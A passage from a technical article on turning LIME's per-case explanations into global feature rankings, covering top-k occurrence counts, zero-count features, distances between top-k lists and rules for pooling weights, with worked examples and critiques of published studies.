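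The change at 7 has confused users. Lightrun's *Changing the num_features parameter in explain_instance gives very different results* reproduces a bug report from a user explaining a gradient-boosted tree model. When the user requested five features, LIME returned weights between 0.12 and 0.41 in absolute size. When they requested ten, it returned ten other features, all with a weight of 0.0. A second user got sensible explanations with fewer than seven features, and explanations containing zeros with seven or more. The ten features in the first report have labels such as "SAILING <= 0.00" and "HANDBALL <= 0.00", which suggests that these columns are zero for almost everyone and vary too little to inform the fit. The list of ten looks more like a numerical fault than a real ranking. Before running LIME on thousands of cases, it is worth checking for lists full of zeros by explaining a few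 cases with K = 5 and again with selection turned off.

Three other details in the code affect which features an analyst can count:

- With the default bins switched off, `highest_weights` in the Python package can drop a feature whose value is close to zero, however large its coefficient is, because it ranks features by the product of the two. The R version selects on the absolute coefficient alone.
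- With the option `lasso_path`, K is only an upper limit. LIME may return fewer features, so some lists can be shorter than k.
- For sparse data, where most entries are zero, `highest_weights` may find fewer than K features with a non-zero product of coefficient and value. The package then fills the remaining places with other columns, in the order they have in the dataset. If k is large enough to reach them, columns near the start of the dataset collect appearances because of their position.

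Turning feature selection off removes all three problems. If a model has so many features that a surrogate using all of them is too slow or too noisy to fit, the next best choice is a K well above the largest k in the table.

### Giving more points to higher ranks

An obvious way to soften the sharp cut-off at k is to give features more points for higher places. A common scheme gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third. The Borda count, originally proposed for elections, gives $d-1$ points for first place, $d-2$ for second, down to zero for last.

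These scores are closely related to the occurrence count. If a feature gets $w_r$ points each time it ranks r-th, and $w_{d+1}$ is zero, its total is

$$S_j=\sum_{k=1}^{d}(w_k-w_{k+1})\,C_j(k).$$

For 3-2-1 points, each of the first three differences is 1, so the score is $C_j(1)+C_j(2)+C_j(3)$. The Borda score adds up the counts from k = 1 to k = d − 1, which gives the same order as sorting the features by their average rank. The formula also shows that if one feature's line in the plot is never below another's, no scheme that gives a higher place at least as many points as a lower one can reverse their order.

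In the ten-case example, 3-2-1 points give B 20, A 18, D 12, C 10 and E 0. The Borda scores are 30, 28, 22, 20 and 0, in the same order. Unlike the count at k = 3, both put D ahead of C, because each of D's four first places earns more than a third place. But with 4-2-1 points, A leads B by 24 to 20. Position weights therefore replace the choice of k with a choice of points, and the order of A and B still depends on that choice. Like the plain count, the points don't reflect the size of the LIME weights.

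In *XAI-based Feature Ensemble for Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Nazat and Abdallah (2024) use 3-2-1 points to combine rankings from six models and three explanation methods: SHAP, LIME and DALEX, a toolkit with its own measure of global importance. For LIME, they rank each model's features by their average absolute weight over the cases, then award points across the models. A position-weighted version of the count table would instead award points in every case of a single model.

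Their rankings are still a good illustration of how k works, with six models in place of n cases. One of their datasets, VeReMi, contains simulated messages between vehicles, and the models use the position and speed of a vehicle in three directions to separate normal messages from anomalous ones. Counting how often each feature is in LIME's top k across the six models gives this:

| Feature | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | 3-2-1 points |
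|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| speed, y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| position, x | 0 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| speed, x | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| position, y | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| speed, z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| position, z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Speed in the y direction leads at k = 1, where position in the x direction never ranks first. Position in the x direction leads at k = 2 and k = 3. The two have almost the same number of points. Both speeds in the table's top rows appear at least as often as position in the y direction at every k, so that part of the order doesn't depend on the choice of k.

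At k = 4, the count can't separate the four leading features. Nazat and Abdallah trained three new classifiers on the top four features from each ranking, to test whether their combined ranking gave better features than SHAP, LIME or DALEX alone. But all four rankings have the same top four features in different orders, so the classifiers received the same information each time. CatBoost, one of the three, was 82% accurate with every list. A comparison at k = 2 or k = 3 could have distinguished the rankings.

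A points scheme also needs to award points for at least as many places as the final list has, because it can't rank features that earn none. For a second dataset, with readings from ten vehicle sensors, Nazat and Abdallah publish a top five for LIME that includes the protocol sensor. In their rankings, that sensor never comes higher than fourth for any of the six models, so it earns no points under the 3-2-1 rule. The plausibility sensor comes second for one model and earns two points, but isn't in the published five. Either they used another rule for the lower places or there is an error in the table.

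## Features that never appear in the table

Most count tables have zero-count features, which do not appear in the top-k list for any case. They are almost unavoidable for text. With 50 documents and k = 5, the lists have 250 places, so at most 250 words can have a count above zero. If the documents contain 5,000 different words, at least 95% of them have a count of zero, regardless of the model.

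### Why a count can be zero

A zero can have at least six causes, which look the same in the count table. The analyst can tell them apart with a few extra checks:

| Cause | Check | Sign of this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignores the feature | Change its value in real cases | The predictions never move |
| The feature ranks just below the cut-off | Look up its rank in a run that returns all features | Its usual rank is a little above k |
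| LIME's feature selection dropped it | Turn selection off and keep k the same | It enters the top k |
| It matters only for a kind of case missing from the sample | Explain some cases of that kind | It enters their top-k lists |
| The word or attribute was absent | Count the cases that contain it | There are none, or very few |
| Its effects cancel out in the surrogate | Change its value in real cases | The predictions move, but the LIME weights stay near zero |

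In Dieber and Kirrane's rain study, several features drop out of the table when k is small. Morning pressure never ranked first for the logistic regression, so its count falls from 20 at k = 5 to zero at k = 1. Wind gust direction, rain today and morning temperature appeared least often in the study, with counts of five, seven and eight. None of them ranked first or second, so all three would have a count of zero at k = 2.

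A missing kind of case is harder to notice because the LIME output doesn't show that it's missing. Suppose 3% of a hospital's patients take a blood thinner, and the model uses a clotting test only for them. A random sample of 50 patients has a 22% chance of including none of them (0.97⁵⁰). It takes 99 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and one patient is too few to learn much from. The analyst can use fewer patients by sampling the group separately, then weighting the test's top-k rate in that group by the group's 3% share of the population.

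### Unused features get a weight of zero

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, apart from sampling noise, tabular LIME gives a weight of zero to any column the model doesn't use. The proof assumes numeric columns, the default type of binning, and no feature selection.

Suppose the model doesn't use a certain column. LIME samples each column independently, so the copies that share the case's bin on that column have the same mix of values on the other columns as the copies that don't. The model's output depends only on those other columns, so its average is the same for both groups. The LIME weight estimates the difference between the two averages, which is zero.

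Weighting the copies by closeness doesn't change this, because the kernel is a product of one factor per column. The factor for column $j$ is 1 if the copy is in the case's bin and $e^{-1/2\sigma^2}$ if it isn't. Let $c$ be the average of that factor, $p$ the number of bins, $\pi$ the closeness weight, and $z_j$ a variable that is 1 when the copy shares the case's bin. Garreau and von Luxburg show that the LIME weight is proportional to

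$$pc\,\mathbb{E}[\pi z_j f]-\mathbb{E}[\pi f].$$

If the model does not use column $j$, the factor for that column is independent of everything else in these averages. If $G$ is the average of the model's output times the factors for the other columns, then $\mathbb{E}[\pi f]=cG$ and $\mathbb{E}[\pi z_j f]=G/p$. The expression becomes $cG-cG=0$.

This holds even if the unused column is strongly correlated with one the model uses, because the copies don't preserve the correlation. Garreau and von Luxburg also checked the result on a wine-quality model that ignored six of its columns. LIME's weights for those six scattered around zero over repeated runs.

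A feature's weight is rarely exactly zero in a single run, so it helps to run LIME on the same case with several random seeds. If the weight is only noise, its sign will change from run to run and its average will be close to zero.

### A weight of zero doesn't mean the feature is unused

A feature that the model uses can also get a weight of zero, so the converse of the theorem is false. Suppose a linear model uses a skewed column, such as income, with bin averages of 0, 1, 3 and 8. For a case in the third bin, the column's weight is the slope times (3 − (0 + 1 + 8)/3), which is zero for any slope.

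Garreau and von Luxburg produced this cancellation for every feature at once. They explained one case of a linear model with ten evenly distributed columns, first with four bins per column and then with five. With five bins, the case was in the middle bin of every column, and all ten weights fell to nearly zero. They don't consider this a good property, since the model hadn't changed.

This kind of cancellation affects only some cases. In the income example, a case in the top bin gets a weight of about 6.7 times the slope, so the feature could still reach the top k there. Its total count would be zero only if the sample was unlucky or the slope was too small for the feature to reach the top k in the other bins.

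An interaction between two features can hide both of them in every case. Suppose a model adds 0.3 to its output when exactly one of two columns is above its median. Whether the first column is high or low, the second is on the opposite side in about half of the copies, so the model adds 0.3 about half of the time. With 16 columns and the default kernel, each of the two gets a weight of about 0.003 in absolute value, less than the random error from 5,000 copies (at least 0.005). If k other features have clearly larger weights, both columns have a count of zero, although moving either one across its median changes every prediction by 0.3.

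For nonlinear models, the kernel width can also make a weight zero. When Garreau and von Luxburg varied the width for another wine model, one feature's weight changed sign, so it was zero at some width in between.

### How to report them

The table should list zero-count features by name and mark them "not in the top k". Leaving them out would hide which features LIME considered, and a bare 0 looks like a measurement of importance.

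Their ranks are censored, a statistical term for values known only to lie beyond some limit. If a feature isn't in a case's top-k list, its rank in that case is somewhere between k + 1 and d, the total number of features. Putting it last, at rank d, would be a guess. The features are also tied with one another in the count table, but only because the count doesn't record their order. A run that returns all features can recover it. Here is the ten-case example again, with k = 2:

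| Feature | Occurrence count | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 2 |
| A | 6 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 |
| C | not in the top 2 | 3 |
| E | not in the top 2 | 5 |

C ranks third in every case, while D ranks first in four cases and fourth in the other six. C therefore has a better median rank than D, even though D has a count of 4 and C has a count of 0. It would be a mistake to read C's zero as meaning that C matters less than D in a typical case.

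Median ranks can mislead when reported without the weights. In the earlier example of a model that uses three of its 20 features, each of the 17 unused ones has a median rank of about 12, which looks like moderate importance even though their weights are all noise.

Other global scores have their own conventions for features without any LIME weights. *NormLime* (Ahern, Noack and colleagues, 2020) scores a feature using only the explanations that include it, and assigns 0 if there are none. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) proposes an average over the cases where the feature has a non-zero weight. If there are no such cases, the average is 0/0, and the software may print an error value or drop the row. With either score, one large weight in one case can move a feature from the bottom of the ranking, or from having no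 score, to near the top, so "no estimate" is a more accurate entry than 0 for a feature without any weights.

### How common could the feature be?

Even if a feature is in no top-k list in the sample, it could be in some lists in the wider population. If its true occurrence rate is $r$, the chance of seeing it in none of $n$ independent cases is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $r$ gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

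$$r_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 50 cases the bound is 5.8%, so a feature with no appearances might still be in the top k for about one case in 17. The bound falls to 3.0% for 100 cases and 0.3% for 1,000, and is roughly 3/n for n cases.

The cases must be independent and randomly sampled from the population that the table describes. Fifty hospital visits by ten patients are not independent. If each patient's visits all have nearly the same explanation, the sample is closer to ten cases, for which the bound is 26%.

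The bound also applies to one feature at a time. If 13 features have a count of zero and the analyst wants 95% confidence in all 13 bounds together, a simple correction is to replace 0.05 with 0.05/13. With 50 cases, that raises each bound from 5.8% to 10.5%.

### Rare words and attributes

In LIME's text explanations, a word can get a weight only in documents that contain it. Dividing its top-k count by the total number of documents therefore mixes how common the word is with how much it matters when it occurs. For sparse data, the analyst should also report a second rate, which divides the same count by the number of cases in which the feature was present.

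Suppose a model flags negative product reviews, and LIME explains 1,000 of them with k = 5. These numbers are invented:

| Word | Reviews containing it | Top-5 lists | Rate over all reviews | Rate where present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 950 | 190 | 19% | 20% |
| disappointing | 60 | 48 | 4.8% | 80% |
| counterfeit | 8 | 8 | 0.8% | 100% |
| warranty | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| recalled | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined |

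"The" has a far higher plain count than "counterfeit", even though "counterfeit" makes the top five every time it occurs. About two in three random samples of 50 of these reviews would not contain "counterfeit", so this decisive word would have a count of zero.

"Warranty" and "recalled" both have a count of zero. "Warranty" appears in 40 of the reviews but never in a top-k list, so its rate where present is probably below 7.2%, by the same formula with n = 40. "Recalled" appears in none of the reviews, so its count is not evidence about how the model treats it.

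Van der Linden and colleagues found that the denominator matters for scores based on weights, too. They ranked words for a sentiment classifier and a newsgroup classifier, removed the highest-ranked words from each document, and measured how far the predicted probability fell. Removing the words with the highest summed weights lowered the probability only slightly more than removing words at random. Ranking words by their average weight over occurrences produced a much larger drop. They attribute the difference to common words such as "the" and "and", whose many small weights add up to large sums.

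The number of non-zero LIME weights for a word isn't always the number of documents that contain it. If feature selection keeps "warranty" in only two of the 40 reviews that contain it, an average over the non-zero weights ignores the other 38. The analyst should count the documents that contain the word directly from the text.

Rates where present are unreliable for very rare words. A word that occurs in only one review and makes the top five there has a rate of 100%, but the data are compatible with a true rate as low as 5%. For "counterfeit", which made the top five in all eight reviews containing it, the lower bound is 69% (0.05^(1/8)). Sorting by this lower bound keeps words with one lucky appearance from filling the top of the table. Document length also matters, because a random word has a 25% chance of making the top five in a review with 20 different words, but only a 2.5% chance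 in one with 200.

In tabular data, LIME also gives weights to absent attributes, as with "fatigue = no" in the flu example. Dividing only by the number of cases that have an attribute would misrepresent one that matters mostly when it is absent. Separate rates for cases with and without the attribute are better.

### Comparing tables that list different features

Zero-count features also complicate comparisons between two models, because each table may have features that the other lacks. Take two invented rain models with the same 16 columns, 50 cases each and k = 2. Each table has four features with a count above zero:

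| Place | Model 1 | Count | Model 2 | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | humidity | 44 | temperature | 41 |
| 2 | pressure | 30 | pressure | 33 |
| 3 | wind gust speed | 16 | humidity | 17 |
| 4 | rainfall | 10 | cloud | 9 |

Comparing only the two shared features would ignore most of the disagreement. The comparison should cover the union, which has six features here. Kendall's distance, a standard measure for complete rankings, counts the pairs of features that two rankings put in opposite orders. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, extend it to lists with different members by treating a listed feature as ahead of any unlisted one. Each pair in the union then adds a penalty:

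- If the lists imply opposite orders for the pair, the penalty is 1. If they imply the same order, it is 0.
- If both features are in one list and neither is in the other, the second list doesn't show their order. The penalty is a number $\theta$ that the analyst chooses.

In the example, humidity and pressure swap places, which adds 1. Temperature is ahead of humidity and pressure in model 2's list, but model 1's list has those two and not temperature, which adds 2. Wind gust speed and rainfall are only in model 1's list, and temperature and cloud are only in model 2's, so the four pairs that take one feature from each group add 4. The order of wind gust speed and rainfall is unknown for model 2, and the order of temperature and cloud is unknown for model 1, so these two pairs add $\theta$ each. The other six pairs add nothing, so the distance is $7+2\theta$.

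With $\theta=0$, the distance includes only definite disagreements. Fagin and colleagues call $\theta=1/2$ the neutral choice and prove that it gives the average distance over all possible orders of the missing features. That suits zero-count features, whose order the table doesn't show. In this example, $\theta=1/2$ gives a distance of 8. Two lists of length $L$ with nothing in common have a distance of $L^2+\theta L(L-1)$, which is 22 here, so 8 is 36% of that distance.

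This distance can break the triangle inequality, which means the direct distance between two lists can be longer than a route through a third. That makes it unsuitable for clustering methods that rely on the inequality. Fagin and colleagues also describe a distance that satisfies it. This one places missing features at position $L+1$ and adds up the differences in position, which gives 10 out of a possible 20 here.

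The R function `Kendall2Lists`, described in R Documentation's *Calculate modified Kendall's tau distance*, accepts lists of different lengths. Its penalty defaults to 0, and other values may cause a problem, according to the manual.

Since both models have the same 16 columns, the analyst could instead compare the complete tables, with the zero-count features tied at the bottom. *Partial rankings* (2018) gives a version of Kendall's distance for rankings with ties, which adds the penalty for each pair tied in only one of the rankings. The ten columns in neither list now affect the distance, because model 1's table ranks wind gust speed above them and model 2's ties it with them. At $\theta=1/2$ the distance rises from 8 to 28, so the two versions aren't interchangeable.

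Kendall's distance gives a swap at the bottom of the lists the same penalty as a swap at the top. If the top matters more, rank-biased overlap is a better choice. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced it for incomplete lists that share only some members, such as search results. Let $A_m$ be the share of features that the first $m$ places of the two lists have in common. Rank-biased overlap is a weighted average of these shares:

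$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-\phi)\sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\phi^{m-1}A_m.$$

Rank-biased overlap runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. A smaller $\phi$ puts more weight on the top places. The two rain models' lists share 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2 of their features at depths 1 to 4. With $\phi=0.8$, these shares contribute 0.22. The usual estimate assumes that the last share continues below the end of the lists, which adds 0.20 and gives a total of 0.42. The value could be from 0.32 to 0.61, depending on the order of the features below fourth place. The low end assumes that the lists never share another feature, which is impossible for two models with the same columns.

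Adding the zero-count features to both lists in dataset order creates false agreement, because the tied features then come in the same order in both. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found this effect in search results when they broke ties by document ID. They provide a version of rank-biased overlap that averages over all possible orders of the tied items, for comparing a ranking with a reference. A second version also corrects for the information lost to ties, for comparing two rankings when neither is the reference. The second version fits a comparison of two models' complete count tables.

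## Counting compared with pooling the weights

An alternative to counting appearances is to add up the absolute weights. In the ten-case example, feature D has a weight of 0.05 in six cases and 0.90 in four, for a sum of 3.9. The sums for the other features are 2.0 for A, 1.5 for B, 1.0 for C and 0.1 for E. D therefore ranks first by summed weight but third by count at k = 2, where B ranks first with ten appearances.

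Both rankings describe the same explanations correctly. B is in the top two in all ten cases but never moves the prediction much, while D moves it a great deal in four cases and hardly at all in the other six. Which should rank first depends on what "important" means, and every pooling rule (a formula that turns the weights from many cases into one score per feature) is based on some assumption about that.

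### The rules and their assumptions

Ribeiro and colleagues score a feature by the square root of its summed absolute weights:

$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}|W_{ij}|}.$$

Van der Linden and colleagues identify two assumptions behind this formula. One is that a larger weight means a larger effect on the model, even when the weights come from different cases. The other is that a feature matters more if it occurs in more cases. The square root doesn't affect the order of the features, so this rule gives the same ranking as the plain sum or the mean absolute weight, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i|W_{ij}|$.

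The square root does matter in submodular pick, which looks for the small set of cases $V$ with the highest coverage:

$$c(V)=\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}\bigl[W_{ij}>0\text{ for some }i\in V\bigr]\,I_j.$$

A feature adds its score once, however many of the chosen cases contain it, so a second case with the same features adds nothing. Finding the best set is too slow in general, so the algorithm adds one case at a time, always the one that raises coverage most. Taking the square root of the summed weights favours cases that show several new features over cases that show one very strong one. Suppose one case would add a single feature with a summed weight of 9, and another would add two features with summed weights of 4 each. The first case would raise coverage more without the square root, by 9 compared with 8, but the second raises it more with the square root, by 4 compared with 3.

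Ribeiro and colleagues found that people chose better between models and between features when they saw these cases rather than random ones. But the experiment tested the whole procedure, and as van der Linden and colleagues point out, it does not show whether the scores $I_j$ rank features well.

The average over occurrences, which van der Linden and colleagues propose for text, divides by the number of non-zero weights:

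$$I_j^{\text{avg}}=\frac{\sum_i|W_{ij}|}{\#\{i:W_{ij}\neq 0\}}.$$

Using this average assumes that a feature has a similar effect wherever it occurs. A word that is decisive in posts about hockey but also appears in posts about other subjects loses much of its score. In tabular data with feature selection turned off, every column has a weight in every case, so this average is the same as the mean absolute weight.

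They also propose a homogeneity-weighted score, which favours features whose weights are concentrated in a few classes. Let $S_c$ be the cases that the model assigns to class $c$. The feature's share for that class, and the entropy of its shares, are

$$p_{cj}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S_c}|W_{ij}|}}{\sum_{c'}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S_{c'}}|W_{ij}|}},\qquad H_j=-\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj}.$$

Entropy is 0 if all the weight is in one class and highest if every class has an equal share. The final score is

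$$I_j^{H}=\left(1-\frac{H_j-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}\right)I_j,$$

where $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies of any feature. The feature with the highest entropy always scores zero, no matter how large its weights are. Suppose that the model puts the six cases where A leads in one class and the four where D leads in another. B, C and E have the same weight in all ten cases, so they tie for the highest entropy and all score zero. B thus goes from the top of the count table to the bottom. The rule suits an analyst who wants to know what distinguishes the classes, but it can hide a feature that the model uses for all of them.

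NormLIME, the score by Ahern and colleagues, multiplies each weight by its share of the total weight in that case:

$$S_j=\frac{1}{|E_j|}\sum_{i\in E_j}\frac{|W_{ij}|}{\sum_l|W_{il}|}\,|W_{ij}|,$$

where $E_j$ is the set of explanations that include feature $j$. The assumption is that a weight deserves more credit when it dominates its explanation. NormLIME doesn't put the cases on a common scale, though. Doubling every weight in a case leaves the shares unchanged but doubles the case's contribution.

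Zokaitytė (2025), in *Agreguoto LIME pritaikymo globaliam klasifikavimo modelių paaiškinamumui tyrimas*, a master's thesis in Lithuanian from Kaunas University of Technology, tests two further ideas. One is to give more influence to explanations whose surrogate fits the model well, as measured by R²:

$$I_j^{R^2}=\frac{\sum_i R_i^2\,|W_{ij}|}{\sum_i R_i^2}.$$

Weighting by R² assumes that a better fit makes LIME's weights more trustworthy. But it also gives little influence to cases where the model is hard to approximate, even if they are common. If R² is 0.8 in the cases where A leads and 0.2 in those where D leads, A's score is 0.26 and D's is 0.17, so A overtakes D. An analyst can weight a count in the same way, by giving each appearance $R_i^2$ points, with the same side effect.

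The thesis's other idea is to use each feature's most common absolute weight. Zokaitytė estimates it by fitting a smooth curve to the distribution of the feature's weights (kernel density estimation) and finding the peak. The resulting score is resistant to outliers, but it doesn't reflect effects confined to a minority of cases. D's most common weight is 0.05, so D falls to fourth place.

Here are the scores for the ten-case example under each rule, using the class split and R² values above:

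| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence count, k = 2 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Summed absolute weight | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Square root of the sum | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 1.97 | 0.32 |
| Mean absolute weight | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Homogeneity-weighted | 1.14 | 0 | 0 | 1.97 | 0 |
| NormLIME | 0.089 | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.270 | 0.0001 |
| Mean weighted by R² | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
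| Most common weight | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

### Extreme cases and different scales

The main advantage of counting is that no single case can add more than one point to a feature. Suppose a model predicts the prices of 100 homes. Location has a weight of $30,000 for every home. A swimming pool has a weight of $5,000 for 99 of them and $4 million for one mansion. The summed weights are about $4.5 million for the pool and $3 million for location, so the pool ranks first because of one house. Counting first places gives location 99 points and the pool 1.

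This problem is smaller for classifiers. Under the default bins, a LIME weight is roughly the difference between two average probabilities, so it can't go far beyond 1 in absolute value. A single case out of a thousand therefore has little effect on the sum.

Counting also avoids comparing the sizes of weights from different cases. Van der Linden and colleagues note that these sizes depend on how many features an explanation contains and on the prediction it approximates. A model's output might vary between 0.48 and 0.52 on the altered copies of one case, and between 0.1 and 0.9 on the altered copies of another. The weights in the second explanation could be 20 times as large, and a sum would mostly reflect that case. A count treats the two cases equally. Whether that is better depends on what the ranking is for, because no feature changes the prediction much in the first case, yet k features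 still get a point each.

*Evaluation of Malware Classification Models for Heterogeneous Data* replaces LIME's scores with top-k votes because features on different scales can get misleading scores. But the votes still depend on the order of the weights within each case, so if a feature's unit of measurement inflates its weight, the feature also moves up that order and gets more votes. LIME's default binning is a better remedy because it turns every column into ones and zeros before LIME fits the surrogate.

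Counting discards the size of the effects. A feature that comes a close second counts the same as one that comes a distant second, even when the counts are weighted by position. The simplest solution is to print the mean absolute weight beside the occurrence rate. B would have a rate of 100% and a mean weight of 0.15, and D a rate of 40% and a mean weight of 0.39. A reader could see that B has a modest effect in every case and that D has a large effect in some.

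Some analysts sum the LIME weights first and then count how often each feature appears in the resulting top-k lists. Hu and Sokolova (2021), in *Explainable Multi-class Classification of the CAMH COVID-19 Mental Health Data*, used 6,021 responses to six Canadian surveys from 2020. Their models predicted which survey a response came from. For each survey, they added up the absolute LIME weights over the test cases and listed the top five columns. They then named three columns as the most frequent in these lists for both a random forest and a gradient-boosted model. One is about positive COVID-19 tests and high-risk people close to the respondent, and the other two are about cannabis use.

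For the random forest, all three columns are in all six lists. For the gradient-boosted model, one of the cannabis columns is in two lists and the other is in none, while a second column from the COVID-19 question is in all six. Printing the counts would have exposed the error. The three columns carry a lot of information, since models retrained on them alone were 63% to 64% accurate, compared with 68% for the full models. That result doesn't depend on the faulty tally, but it doesn't show that the original gradient-boosted model relied on both cannabis columns.

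### Why signed weights cancel

All of these rules use absolute weights. Averaging the weights with their signs would reveal little about whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, because the positive and negative weights largely cancel under the default bins.

In the linear model from the first section, a feature's weight is $-4\lambda$, $-1.3\lambda$, $1.3\lambda$ or $4\lambda$, depending on the case's bin. If each bin holds a quarter of the cases, the signed average is zero and the mean absolute weight is about $2.7\lambda$. Ranking by the signed average would therefore put this feature at the bottom, even though increasing its value always raises the model's output.

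The cancellation also occurs with nonlinear models. With a very wide kernel, a weight is proportional to the model's average output in the case's bin minus its average output overall. For any model, these differences average to zero across equally full bins. With the default kernel, the weights of a nonlinear model cancel only approximately.

The calculation assumes that the analyst explains the same class for every case. If LIME explains each case's predicted class instead, the signs flip for some cases and the average needn't be zero. A positive average then means the feature tends to support whichever class the model predicts, not that it favours a particular class. An analyst who wants the direction of an effect should average the signed weights separately for each bin.

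### A deletion test on text

The word-removal test by van der Linden and colleagues, from the previous section, covered three rules: the square-root rule, the average over occurrences and the homogeneity-weighted score. Their sentiment classifier was an LSTM, a neural network that reads the words in order. It labelled sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and was 85% accurate. The dataset had 3,000 sentences, half with each label. The newsgroup classifier was a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short runs of words. It sorted about 20,000 posts into 20 subjects and was about 75% accurate.

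They ran LIME on a separate test set for each model and pooled the weights into three global rankings of words. To score a ranking, they deleted each test document's words one at a time in the global order and averaged the drops in the probability of the originally predicted class. If $x^{(m)}$ is the document after $m$ deletions and $M$ is the maximum number of deletions, the score is

$$\frac{1}{M+1}\left\langle\sum_{m=0}^{M}\Bigl(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(m)})\Bigr)\right\rangle,$$

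where the angle brackets mean an average over the test documents. This adapts an existing measure for single explanations, which deletes words in the order of the document's own explanation.

The score depends on which words are deleted and in what order, so a good ranking produces large drops early. Suppose a sentence starts with a probability of 0.90. Deleting "awful" lowers it to 0.60, and then deleting "slow" lowers it to 0.50. The drops from 0.90 are 0, 0.30 and 0.40, and their average, the score at $M=2$, is 0.23. If "slow" is deleted first and lowers the probability only to 0.80, the drops are 0, 0.10 and 0.40, and the score is 0.17.

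Van der Linden and colleagues deleted up to 20 words from each review sentence and up to 50 from each newsgroup post, and compared the results with the average of five random orders. The square-root rule had a small lead over random order, which appeared only after the first few deletions. The scores of the two alternatives, averaging over occurrences and weighting by homogeneity, rose steeply from the start. Averaging did slightly better on the review sentences, while homogeneity weighting did better on the newsgroup posts, by a wider margin.

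They suggest the number of classes explains this difference. With two classes, an explanation for one is also an explanation for the other. With 20, a word that is decisive for a few subjects has a lower average because it gets small weights in posts about the rest. The homogeneity-weighted score doesn't penalise such a word as much. Their lists of top words fit this account. For eight of the newsgroups, the square-root rule's top ten mixed distinctive words with common words and punctuation, while the homogeneity-weighted lists had distinctive words for most of the subjects.

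This is good evidence that summed weights are a poor way to rank words, but it is less certain how much better averaging is. The same documents supplied the LIME weights and served as the deletion test. If a word occurs in only one test sentence, its average over occurrences is its LIME weight in that sentence. Deleting such words in "global" order is then close to deleting them in the order of the sentence's own explanation. Ranking words on one set of documents and deleting them from another would avoid this problem.

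### Whether common words also distort counts

The common words that inflate summed weights could also inflate occurrence counts, because a count also adds over documents, but the top-k cut-off changes how serious the problem is. Van der Linden and colleagues didn't test whether these words inflate counts.

In the earlier example of 1,000 product reviews, "the" appeared in 950 reviews and made the top five in 190 of them, while "disappointing" appeared in 60 and made the top five in 48. Suppose their average absolute weights are 0.02 and 0.30 in the reviews that contain them. Their summed weights are nearly equal, at 19 and 18, but by count "the" leads by about four to one. Counting makes the problem worse here because a word with a tiny weight still adds one to its count whenever fewer than five words in the review have larger absolute weights.

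Longer reviews have more strong words to fill the top five places, so the result could be reversed. If "the" made the top five in only 2% of the reviews containing it, its count would be 19, well below the 48 for "disappointing". Its many small weights would still sum to 19, but most of them would no longer add to its count.

Counting is most biased toward common words when documents are short and k is large. If every sentence has five words and k is 5, every word makes the list, so a word's count is just the number of sentences that contain it. A smaller k reduces this bias, as does dividing each word's count by the number of documents that contain it.

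Ordinary tabular columns don't have this problem in the same form, because every column has a value in every case.

### Tests on images and tables

Ahern and colleagues tested NormLIME on a network that recognises handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. They asked people which of four images, each made with a different method, best highlighted the pixels that distinguish a digit from other digits. The 83 people whose answers they kept gave NormLIME 939 votes, LIME 438, and two methods based on the network's gradients 151 and 132. People found NormLIME's images more convincing, but a convincing image can still misrepresent the model.

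In their second test, Ahern and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked pixels, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy it lost. Removing half of the pixels did not reduce accuracy with either NormLIME's or SHAP's ranking. When they removed 60% or more, SHAP and LIME both did better than NormLIME. NormLIME had a clearer lead when they ranked the outputs of one of the network's inner layers instead of pixels. Removing 80% of those outputs did not reduce accuracy with NormLIME's ranking, but reduced it by 0.3 percentage points with LIME's.

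Because the network is retrained each time, this test measures which features are useful for recognising digits, not which ones the original network relied on. The baseline that Ahern and colleagues label LIME also differs from the rule by Ribeiro and colleagues. It takes the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which gives large weights more influence than summing their absolute values does.

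For a model with known coefficients, there is a more direct check. Zokaitytė trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on each of three tables:

- health survey data on 70,692 people, with 21 columns, for predicting diabetes;
- data on 1,000 German loan applicants, with 35 columns, for predicting credit risk;
- data on 581,012 patches of forest, with 54 columns, for predicting which of seven types of forest grows there.

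She pooled the LIME weights with each rule and compared the results with the logistic regression's coefficients. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. These are averages over ten repetitions:

| Rule | Diabetes | Credit | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute weight | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Mean weighted by R² | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| NormLIME | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
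| Homogeneity-weighted | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Most common weight, with R² weighting | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.43 |

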